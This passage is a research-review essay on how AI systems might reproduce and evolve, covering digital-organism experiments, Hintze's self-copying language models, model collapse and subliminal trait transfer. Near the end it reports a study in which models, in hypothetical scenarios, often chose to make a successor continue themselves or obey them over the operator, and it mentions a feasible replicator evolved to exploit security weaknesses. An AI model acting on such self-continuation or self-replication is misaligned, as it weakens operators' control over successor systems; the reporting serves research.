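Harris considers random, symmetrical steps a poor description of AI systems that design their successors, and builds a different model for them. The trade-off still matters wherever retraining has unpredictable results. One training recipe might produce an outstanding model only when dozens of settings are exactly right, while another produces a good model almost every time. If each generation disturbs the settings a little, the reliable recipe could outcompete the other even though its best model is worse. Engineers can also make a narrow peak safer. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* finds that simulated organisms stay on a higher, narrower peak more easily when their genes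 interact less and each gene affects fewer traits. Splitting a program into parts that can change without breaking one another probably helps for the same reason.

### Copying that is too accurate

More accurate copying protects against all of these failures, but systems that are copied exactly can't evolve. Some intermediate error rate must therefore be best for long-term improvement, though selection doesn't reliably find it.

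Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, used digital organisms to test whether natural selection finds the best mutation rate for long-term adaptation. They ran populations at fifteen fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations, and the populations with about 4.6 mutations per program per generation ended up fittest. They then let the mutation rate evolve by having each program pass on its own. The rates settled far below 4.6, whether they started above or below it. Populations that started above 4.6 evolved past it and ended up much less fit than populations held there.

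This happens because most mutations that have any effect harm a lineage immediately, whereas a helpful mutation may take a long time to appear. Clune and colleagues put programs with the best long-term mutation rate in competition with otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations, which was too soon for their inability to improve to matter.

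The wait for a helpful mutation is longest when programs must get worse before they can reach a better design. In simpler simulations where each step toward the better design was an improvement, near-optimal mutation rates evolved. When the programs had to pass through a long series of less fit designs, the rates fell far too low.

Organisms never copy themselves with perfect accuracy, but Hintze points out that a language model can set its mutation rate to zero. Among his populations that inherited mutating weights, some went into mutational meltdown and others stopped changing because their mutation rate reached zero. A lineage can avoid both outcomes by copying most of itself exactly and confining changes to the parts where they are likely to help. Some disease-causing bacteria do something similar, with high mutation rates at only a few places in their DNA. Developers do it whenever they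 edit one component of a working system and leave the rest unchanged.

### From copied files to retrained models

Eigen's threshold is rarely a problem for AI lineages that pass on files. A model with 0.6 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 10 billion bits. Even if a single wrong bit ruined the copy, and the best variant left only twice as many copies as its rivals, an error rate of one in 14 billion bits would be low enough. Computers can achieve this by calculating short fingerprints of the original and the copy, and copying again if they differ. The threshold matters more when a model has to write out a long program or set of notes again for each successor.

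The losses that matter most come from retraining. A newly trained model can behave just like its parent even if all its weights differ, so counting the differences wouldn't show how accurate the copy is. The useful measure of fidelity is the share of the parent's advantage that its successors keep.

Plant and animal breeders have long used an equation for this purpose. Let m be the average score of a population, and suppose the selected parents score m + S on average. S is the selection differential, the amount by which the chosen parents beat the population from which they came. If a parent with score z has successors that average m + h²(z − m), then h², the heritability, is the share of its advantage that they keep. Averaging over the selected parents puts the next generation at m + h²S. The response to selection, R, is the rise in the average, so

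R = h²S

Suppose a group of models averages 60 points on a test and a developer picks parents that average 70. If their successors average 64, then S is 10, R is 4, and the successors have kept 40% of the advantage.

The equation assumes that training doesn't lower every successor's score by some fixed amount, c. In Brandon's population of twelve, such a shift cancelled the whole gain. With the shift included, R = h²S − c, so the average rises only if h²S is greater than c. To measure the shift separately from the share of the parents' advantage that is lost in copying, the developer would also have to train successors from average parents. If those successors scored 58, the shift would be 2 points. The successors of the selected parents score 6 points more than that, so they keep 60% of their parents' advantage before the 2-point shift is subtracted.

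Part of a parent's advantage may also be luck. A model picked because it scored highest of twenty will usually do worse on new questions, even without retraining. If the selected parents fell from 70 to 67 on a new test, then luck accounts for 3 of the 6 points their successors seem to have lost. Testing parents and successors on the same new questions keeps this drop from being mistaken for a loss caused by training.

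Measured fidelity also depends on the baseline. Hintze scores a child by how much of its parent's margin over random guessing it keeps. This is a sensible test of whether general knowledge survives, but it can make fidelity look much better than it is for selection. Suppose that guessing scores 25 on a test, most models score 70, the selected parent scores 75, and its child scores 70. The child has kept 90% of the parent's margin over guessing but none of the advantage that led to the parent's selection.

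### What to measure

| Failure | What to measure | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the error threshold | Offspring per variant, times the share that keep the improvement | The best variant still leaves the most offspring, but its share of the population keeps falling |
| Extinction through fatal errors | Working successors per system | The average stays below 1 |
| Muller's ratchet | How many systems still match the best earlier version, tested on old skills as well as new ones | The best score drops in small steps and never recovers |
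| Mutational meltdown | Population size and working successors per system, over time | Both fall together, and faster each generation |
| Survival of the flattest | The spread of scores among each variant's successors | A variant with a lower top score takes over, and its successors are more consistent |
| Freezing | Differences between parents and successors | Successors are identical to their parents and scores stop changing |
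| Training loss | Heritability and any general downward shift | Selected parents are well above average, but the next generation's average doesn't rise |

A flat score can mean that copying is either too inaccurate or too accurate for progress. If the successors differ from one another and the selected parents still do better on a fresh test, training is probably failing to pass on their advantage, and a better method of transfer could restore progress. If the successors are all the same, more accurate transfer won't help, because there are no differences to select from. Scores can also level off because the models are close to the test's maximum score, in which case a harder test should reveal differences between parents and successors.

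## Experiments in which programs and small language models reproduce

Researchers have run populations of self-copying programs since the early 1990s. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more copies, so nobody has to pick the survivors. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used one such system, Avida, to test whether selection could build a complicated ability from simpler ones.

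### A logic function that evolved only on top of simpler ones

An organism in Avida is a loop of instructions, chosen from a set of 26, that runs on its own simulated processor. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of being miscopied, and each new organism also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. A copy of the ancestor therefore had 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations on average. Each population held 3,600 organisms, and every newborn replaced either its parent or a neighbour.

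The organisms competed for processing time, which they needed to copy themselves. They got more of it by correctly computing any of nine logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Computing a function that requires at least n NANDs multiplied an organism's share of processing time by 2^n, so the simplest functions doubled it. The hardest function, EQU, marks the positions where two numbers agree. It requires at least five NANDs, so computing it multiplied the share by 32. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

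EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations within about 16,000 generations when all nine functions were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded. The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million in the populations that had every reward. But there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the ancestor's length, and without the smaller rewards, selection did not favor programs containing the parts from which EQU could be built. This is good evidence of accumulation, because the last improvement appeared only where selection had preserved earlier ones.

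No particular simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues also ran ten populations in each of 36 environments, each of which left out the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34%, and at least once in every environment.

In one population, the researchers traced the winning line back to the ancestor. EQU appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed from its parent. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect on it and 18 lowered it. The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. A single mutation had completed it, but 22 of the 35 instructions were also used for simpler functions.

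The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had cut fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had that version of the program. When Lenski and colleagues reversed this harmful mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, the organism could no longer perform it. EQU depended on a harmful mutation in this way in three of the 23 populations that evolved it. A population of 3,600 can carry a few harmful variants for a generation or two, but a developer who keeps a single AI system and rejects every version that scores lower than the last would have discarded them.

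Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the right intermediate steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a fair defence of the theory, but someone still had to choose which functions to reward, and there were only nine. Once the winning lineage could perform all nine, it could improve only by copying itself more efficiently.

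### A string that trains its own reader

Avida's organisms copy themselves one instruction at a time, which isn't how a neural network works. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained a network to output its own weights. When they also had it classify images, training favoured classification at the expense of replication. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) points out that such a network depends on outside machinery to train and copy it, and that a network trained only to reproduce its weights can't evolve. The neural programs in that study use their own output as input while they replicate. Under selection, later generations needed less training time for a given task.

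Hintze allows his organisms outside help, arguing that every organism needs some. A virus, for example, uses its host's entire copying machinery. In his experiments, software he calls the box runs the programs, starts the training and collects the output. It applies the same rules to every organism and doesn't determine what an offspring will be. It also blocks access to the internet and to other organisms' files, so a parent can't just pass on its model file.

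In the basic version, each model inherits a string of text that is both a program and the model's training material. The box runs the string to train the new model, then gives it a fixed prompt. The model's reply becomes the string for the next generation.

The box draws the model's output one byte (roughly one character) at a time, at random, using the model's probabilities. If the model gives the right byte a probability of 99%, the box will draw a wrong one about once in a hundred tries. These errors are the mutations. The chance of an exact copy is p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L, where p_i is the probability the model gives to the right byte at position i. This is Eigen's q^L with a separate accuracy for each symbol, so a lineage's mutation rate depends on how well its models memorize the string.

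The first ancestor was a string of 1,791 bytes that trained a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, which corresponds to roughly one wrong byte in 5,400. All 17 altered copies failed to reproduce. In one, an error had changed the name the trained model was to be saved under, so the box couldn't find the model.

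Lethal errors can't show whether mutations are inherited, so Hintze added about 1,000 bytes of comments, which the model copies but the computer never runs. One offspring had a misspelled word in a comment and still worked. All 20 of its children had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 children of one of those children.

Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent, wrote the ancestral strings and the box and ran every experiment. Hintze, the paper's only author, directed it and checked the results. Replication by a second team would therefore be more valuable than usual. The experiments also start from a designed organism, so they do not show how one could arise without a designer. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) studies self-replication that emerges among programs instead of being built in.

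### Which large models could write such a string

Hintze then tested whether other language models could write a working string. He gave each model a description of the box and up to five rounds to get the program right, with an error report after each failure. A model succeeded if its string led to a working grandchild.

Five of the nine flagship models succeeded: GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Laguna S 2.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3.5 Super. Of the other four, Grok 4.7 produced only plans, Nemotron 3 Ultra did not produce a working grandchild, and Inkling was unavailable. A content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although the same model had written the ancestral strings as a coding agent. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights also succeeded (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B), but none of the 18 models that Hintze ran on local hardware did. Most models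 had one conversation each, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't do the task. The failures of the smallest models are stronger evidence, because those with up to 8 billion weights had ten conversations each.

Each large model in this test designed a tiny model that only outputs its string, rather than reproducing itself. None of the large model's weights or general knowledge passed into the tiny one. Two of the seven successful strings also make the new model's most likely outputs even more likely before sampling, which reduces copying errors. This helps if the goal is reliable copying, but it leaves less variation for selection to act on.

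### Selection for accurate copying

For selection to improve a copier gradually, some mutations must change it slightly without breaking it. Hintze therefore built a deliberately poor copier of 2,750 bytes whose training settings came from 48 short comment lines. Each line did a little arithmetic, and the totals set values such as the network's width and learning rate. An error in one of these lines changed a setting but couldn't stop the program from running. This original copier's learning rate was so low that only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

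Each of the 100 organisms in a generation had the same computing budget, B. Training its own model cost C, and each offspring cost a further R, so the number of offspring was

k = (B − C)/R, rounded down

With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, all in trillions of arithmetic operations, the ancestor could have 24 offspring. On average, about 1.3 of them (24 × 0.055) would be exact copies, barely above the required minimum of more than one per organism. If only exact copies counted, a lineage founded by one such organism would still die out by chance slightly more than half the time.

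Starting with 100 organisms didn't remove the risk, because the box pooled all the offspring, working or not, and drew the next 100 at random. On average, only five or six of those 100 would be exact copies. Some altered copies also worked, but the population still had only 7 to 12 working organisms in generations 1 to 3.

Two mutations then spread through the population. Each deleted the line break between two settings lines, which disabled both. The table shows one organism at each stage.

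| Organism | Cost of training (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made the network slightly wider. Training took more computation, so the organism had fewer offspring, but many more of them were exact copies. The second raised the learning rate two and a half times and made training continue until the model had memorized the string more firmly. By generation 16, an average of 92% of a working organism's offspring were exact copies, and all 88 working organisms descended from the ancestor through both mutations. If errors are independent, the rise from 5.5% to 92% means the average number of errors per copy fell from 2.9 to 0.08.

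This is clear evidence of selection on inherited differences in a language model. The evidence that gains accumulated is weaker. The second mutation arose among carriers of the first, but two steps are a short sequence, and the second might have worked nearly as well alone. There was also little left to gain. Copying can't be more than 100% accurate, and each organism had a budget of 40 and used 1 per offspring, so even one that used nothing on training could leave only 40 offspring.

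In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents by training speed alone, without counting their working offspring. In generation 17, a mutant that had lost its settings lines barely trained its model, which made it extremely fast. It filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. Under the fixed budget, the same mutant might have had almost 40 offspring but would have had no grandchildren. A developer who selected AI systems for cheap training could make the same mistake if nobody checked whether the systems' successors still worked.

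### One selected task among unselected text

Hintze's next experiments followed single lineages for up to 300 steps, because whole populations would have required too much computation. At each step, the best child replaced its parent, even if the parent was better. Each lineage carried different content in its string, and only one lineage was selected for performance on a task.

The task is a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has four sensors with a blind spot between them, so it can't tell the blocks apart from a single set of readings and needs to use its two bits of memory. A table of 64 letters controls the agent, with one letter for every combination of sensor readings and memory. Each letter stands for one of 12 combinations of a move and a new memory state, so there are 12^64 possible tables, or about 10^69. A random table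 handles about 47% of the 80 test trials correctly, and the best table that ignores memory handles 77.5%.

A model that had firmly memorized its string would rarely vary the table. The ancestor's string therefore included a mechanism that made the model uncertain about only the table's 64 letters. This mechanism trained the model on eight versions of the string, each with about one in 16 of those letters replaced at random. As a result, a child's table differed from its parent's in about four letters, while most children copied the rest of the string exactly.

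At each step, the box scored the tables of 20 offspring and continued with the best offspring that could itself reproduce. The lineage's score started at 47.5%, passed 77.5% within eight steps, and reached 90% at step 41 and 100% at step 107. By then the box had sampled about 2,140 offspring. That many independent random tables would almost certainly all have scored far below 100%.

The language model didn't speed up the search. Hintze ran the same procedure in 30 simulated lineages in which an ordinary program changed the letters, and they improved at about the same rate. The model supplied inheritance and random variation but didn't use an understanding of the game to choose better changes. Hintze warns that a small replicator selected to exploit a security weakness is feasible. The experiment makes that plausible for tasks that an evaluator can score in small steps using few resources,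 although he showed such improvement only on catching blocks.

Content that didn't affect selection gradually deteriorated. One lineage carried a short story, which shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 and lost its title and many words. Another carried 100 facts in question-and-answer form, and its trainer taught the model to answer the questions as well as copy them. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had mutated, mostly in the question, and the model answered 84 questions correctly.

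Even the copying machinery decayed in the block-catching lineage, because selection depended only on performance in the game. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy. At step 97, while the lineage was still improving at the game, another mutation damaged the mechanism that varied the table, so that it could no longer write three of the 12 letters.

The lineage that carried the story was selected for copying accurately and with few operations. The number of operations needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. Along the way, the lineage lost its attention layer, which ordinary language models depend on to relate each piece of text to the text before it. A model that only has to recite one string can do without attention by storing which byte belongs in each position.

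### Copying weights with random changes

Hintze also tested a method that takes less compute, in which a model's weights are copied and a few are changed at random. In this method, the string that each model writes does the copying and isn't inherited. The string also contains the block-catching table.

The models had 10,761 weights, and Hintze used four mutation rates, from 3 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per weight. On average, mutation changed about one weight per copy at the highest rate and about one weight every 31 copies at the lowest. He ran 100 populations of 100 models at each rate for up to 5,000 generations. Models reproduced in proportion to 1.2^c, where c is the number of trials that a model's table handled correctly.

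The ancestor's table handled half of the trials correctly. At generation 5,000, working models averaged between 57% and 60% at every rate, and the best population reached 77%. Weak selection doesn't explain the small improvement, because a model that scored 60% had on average 1.2^8, or 4.3, times as many children as one that scored 50%.

The likelier explanation is that a random change to the weights could affect any part of the string. Program code made up 1,430 of the string's 2,030 bytes, so most mutations that changed the string damaged the program. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out. At the next rate down, 12 died out, and the share of working models fell from about 90% to 26%. The two lowest rates did less damage, but their final averages were no better.

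Another 12 populations at the highest rate stopped changing. In each, a stray symbol had turned the instruction that mutates the weights into a comment, so the computer skipped it. Models with this error took over because none of their children had harmful new mutations. Clune and colleagues had found that non-mutating programs win in the short run when researchers supply them. In Hintze's experiment, such programs arose without being supplied, independently and through the same fault in all 12 populations.

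Hintze then tried to prevent freezing by giving zero fitness to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations he ran under this rule died out. Some melted down, and in others too few children differed from their parents. These results count against evolution by random changes to all of a model's weights. They leave open whether a better design could protect the copying program and vary only the useful parts, as the block-catching lineage did when it passed on a string.

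### Teaching a child of a real language model

All the models so far were tiny and had learned little beyond their own strings. Hintze's last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with general knowledge. It was too small to write a working string itself, so he first fine-tuned it to recite a 14,258-byte string containing instructions for generating text from the parent and training a child on that text.

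The child had the parent's architecture but started with random weights. For each token in the generated text, training moved the child's probabilities for the next token closer to the parent's, which gave the child more information than the chosen token alone would have. The child also practised reciting the string. Hintze saved versions of the child at several points in one training run, after between 25 million and 2 billion tokens of text.

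The child learned the string much sooner than it learned the parent's knowledge. At 2 billion tokens, 13 of 16 sampled strings worked and 11 were exact copies. Hintze measured knowledge with seven standard tests. He defines recovery as the share of the parent's margin over guessing that the child kept, and it averaged 0.36. Recovery was 0.78 on a science test that supplies a helpful paragraph, 0.12 on a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, and zero on a set of harder science questions, where the parent was only 14 points above chance and there was less margin to recover. Other measurements also showed a large loss.

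| Measurement | Parent | Child at 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts passed, easy programming tasks | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts passed, medium programming tasks | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts passed, hard programming tasks | 34% | 0% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 14.5 | 29 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so the child was about twice as uncertain as its parent. When the parent's facts were ranked by its confidence in them, the child kept half of the top third and a quarter of the rest.

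The test covers one taught generation. Hintze also trained one grandchild, using a string that a child had written. That grandchild was trained on only 100 million tokens and had no working offspring. He expects each further generation to lose more knowledge. If every child recovered 36% of its parent's margin, a grandchild would have 13% of the original margin and a great-grandchild less than 5%. The actual loss per generation could be larger or smaller, and more training would change it.

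It is uncertain how much further training would help. The curve that best fits the recovery scores on the seven tests levels off at 0.41, give or take 0.09, so 100 billion tokens would be hardly better than 2 billion. But a straight line fits about as well, and the curve's 90% range reaches 0.65 at 10 billion tokens. The fit for factual questions predicts more improvement, with 57 correct answers at 10 billion tokens and 76 at 100 billion. Hintze's remark that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would know about two thirds of what its parent knows is closer to this forecast than to the one for the seven tests. All of these forecasts extend well beyond the data, which come from a single training run.

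Training a child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days. Hintze calculates that training 100 of them would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card, and concludes that evolving a population of good copies is currently infeasible. That is true for the amateur he has in mind, but the children can be trained in parallel. At the rental prices he gives for a data-centre chip, each generation of 100 would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000, which a laboratory could afford. The greater obstacle is that, by his estimates, even these children would lose much of their parents' knowledge.

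### The untested combination

No model in Hintze's study could both write a working string and pass on its abilities with little compute. The smallest model that wrote a working string has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the model used in the teaching test. Copying a model's weights and then fine-tuning the copy could avoid this problem, because the copy would start with all its parent's abilities and only the extra training would vary.

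Hintze didn't test this, with or without passing on the fine-tuning text. He cites systems that do parts of it, including language models that write their own fine-tuning data and populations of models that researchers merge and mutate, but he knows of none in which the training text is inherited, mutated and selected. A test would have to follow such a lineage for several generations and measure its old abilities as well as the one being selected for. His results with the story, the facts and the copying machinery suggest that abilities nobody selects for may be lost first.

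## Checking what survives when a model trains its successor

A parent that teaches a successor through its outputs passes on its responses to prompts, not its weights. Somebody may filter the responses, and training then adjusts the successor until it responds similarly. In Hintze's work, a successor taught this way lost most of its parent's knowledge in one generation. Responding, filtering and training can each contribute to such a loss.

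The parent responds to each prompt by assigning a probability to every possible next token and sampling one at a time. The resulting text is only a sample of what the parent could have produced, and a fact that no prompt brings up never reaches the successor. Filtering removes more, including some text worth keeping. Where the remaining text doesn't settle a question, the successor's answer depends on its starting weights and on how the training method tends to fill gaps.

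If the successor is better than its parent, the improvement must also have entered at some step in this sequence. It could come from the filter, other text in the training set, or a training goal other than imitation.

### How repeated sampling loses variety

The simplest example replaces the language model with a normal distribution (a bell curve), which has only a mean and a variance, σ². Draw n numbers from it and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Then draw n numbers from the new distribution, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is a little too low on average:

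E[fitted variance] = (1 − 1/n) σ²

With 100 numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each time. After 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

Even that figure overstates what a typical chain keeps, because a few chains with unusually high variance pull the average up. The median chain keeps only about 13%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate and stops the expected variance from falling, but the median chain still drops to about 36% after 100 generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero in the long run with probability 1, for any fixed sample size.

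The same thing happens to separate items such as words or facts. Diversity here is the chance that two random draws differ. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) shows that if each generation copies the frequencies in N draws from the last, expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each time, the same factor as for the bell curve. Rare items disappear first. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from 100 draws about 90% of the time, and once it is missing, nothing in the chain can bring it back.

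With a million draws, the loss per generation is one part in a million. Language models train on far more than 100 examples, so sampling alone should reduce the variety of common language very slowly. Rare facts can still be lost, since each might appear only a few times even in a large collection of text.

### Model collapse and the effect of keeping old data

Shumailov and colleagues called this kind of degeneration model collapse and published the first large result on it in language models. They fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, then had it continue every passage to produce an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process. With no original text after the first generation, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. When they included a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training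 data, performance fell only slightly.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the loss worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it leaves out unusual text. Later models in the chain also wrote some passages that the first model would never have produced, which suggests that errors were accumulating too.

But developers don't usually throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. Error on test stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Adding stories also makes the dataset bigger, so the researchers tried a dataset that grew equally fast but contained only synthetic stories. Error still rose, though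 more slowly.

For linear models, they could prove why. Each generation's fit introduces some error, and the total after n generations, as a multiple of the first generation's error, is

- n, if new data replace the old,
- about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, if the dataset grows but is all synthetic,
- at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if new data join the old.

In the last case, the newest data make up 1/i of the set at generation i, so the squared error they introduce is weighted by 1/i². The sum of these weights never exceeds about 1.64, however long the chain. After 100 generations, the three totals are 100, 5.2 and 1.6.

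The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and one of the experiments fits it poorly. In a chain of models that generated faces, error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories, so the data that stabilise a chain evidently don't have to be made by humans, as long as they come from outside the chain.

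The outside share can shrink over the generations, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. In a simplified model by Zenil and colleagues, each generation moves some fraction of the way back toward a fixed reference distribution. If the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the original discrepancy eventually vanishes. If they shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of it remains permanently.

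*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the bound that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found for accumulated data, because a bounded error can still stop falling. That would be a serious problem for a lineage that is meant to improve. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites evidence that collapse removes the rare cases in a distribution rather than weakening everything equally, and that language models can stay fluent while losing facts. An average score could easily miss these losses.

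*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), the most detailed of the newer experiments, followed two models with 7 billion weights for ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on them, so only text passed down the chain. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structure. This score rose to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Discarding the 30% of passages that did worst on tests of whether a reader could recover their content prevented the decline, but discarding a random 30% didn't. The model that scored the passages was larger than the ones that wrote them, so the filter brought in ability from outside the chain.

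### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor can also inherit traits that nobody meant to teach. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass its preference for an animal to another model through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. They told the teacher model that it loved wolves, had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and removed any answer with anything else in it. They then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction about wolves, and asked it for its favourite animal. In one configuration, the chance that it mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

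Cloud and colleagues traced the effect to a shared starting model. A simplified version of their argument goes as follows. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Its outputs then change by Jd, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. Training the student to match those outputs, with squared error and a small step η, moves its weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and d is

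d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, if it moves at all, even when the prompts have nothing to do with wolves. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

But a preference may still pass from teacher to student when nothing guarantees that it will. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small Pythia models. The table shows the share of runs in which the student's preference was stronger than that of every control student, and the median rise in those runs.

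| What teacher and student shared | Runs beating every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect can occur without a shared starting model, but sharing one makes it far stronger when students train on sampled numbers. When students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same starting model.

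The two teams disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, and report that it disappears when all the weights are trained. Tang and colleagues found it when training all the weights of a much smaller model. Both teams could be right about the models they tested. Nief and colleagues also found that the wolf preference almost vanished, falling to 12.9%, when they left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. A test that uses only one kind of prompt might therefore miss an inherited trait.

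### When small biases grow

The experiments with animals follow a trait for one generation. Psychologists and linguists have studied longer chains, in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's lesson, under the name of iterated learning. Its central theorem, which Guo and colleagues credit to Griffiths and Kalish (2007), concerns ideal learners who start with a prior p(h), the probability they give each possible language h before seeing any data. Each learner updates on the data x and adopts a language at random according to the updated probabilities. If the languages in one generation are distributed according to the prior, then in the next generation language h′ has probability

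Σ_h p(h) Σ_x P(x|h) P(h′|x) = Σ_x P(x) P(h′|x) = p(h′)

A chain that starts at the prior therefore stays there, and under mild conditions one that starts anywhere else drifts toward it. Eventually the first speaker's language is lost and only the learners' own expectations remain.

If learners pick the most likely language instead of drawing one at random, a slight bias can grow much larger. When the data don't settle a question, a learner who leans 60 to 40 toward one answer will give that answer every time. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik that ran for 300 generations, each with ten small neural networks. "Monotone" quantifiers, such as "some" (if some dogs run fast, some dogs run), were slightly easier for the networks to learn than irregular ones, such as "an even number of". In many settings,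 quantifiers that started out random became almost entirely monotone over the generations.

The theorem applies to language models only by analogy, since training is not ideal updating, but there is experimental support for the analogy. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites work in which iterated learning gradually amplified subtle biases in language models. The amplified bias need not be harmful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that chains of simplified networks can settle on well-structured data instead of degrading. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that, for any discrete class of languages, a chain can preserve what it was taught if the lessons get steadily longer.

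### Successors built to continue their makers

In all these cases, the parent has no say in how its successor is trained. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked what models would choose if they had one. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on short dialogues stating that "I" refers to the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgments.

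In one scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor and is about to retire. It can make the successor a continuation of itself, make the successor put the model's instructions above the operator's, or have the successor follow the operator. In another, the model can increase the share of one self-conception in the successor's training data. The table shows averages over the five models.

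| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Obeys the model first | Follows the operator | Increases its own self-conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4% | 0% | 96% | not applicable |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% |
| Family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% |

A successor can belong to the same family or have the same goal as the model that trains it, but can't be the same running process. The first three columns fit the hypothesis that models favour continuation when the successor could count as themselves. The last column fits less well, because models trained to identify with a running process also spread that identity, in 69% of responses. Perhaps they simply favoured the wording they had just been trained on.

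Hao and Ho gave models a choice between letting the successor keep the thing they identified with and only teaching the successor the matching belief. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences kept the thing itself in 94% to 98% of responses and chose the belief alone in 2% or 3%. Untrained models also kept their preferences 98% of the time, so the training didn't create the tendency to keep preferences.

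These were hypothetical multiple-choice questions, with one training run per variant, and no model was shaping a real successor. Still, models that help prepare training data could pass on a self-description this way even if it didn't make the successor more capable.

### How a successor can exceed its parent

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann wondered why machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, while organisms have descendants more complex than they are. He proposed a critical level of "complication" below which machines make only simpler machines, and above which they can make machines at least as complex as themselves, in a process that "can become explosive".

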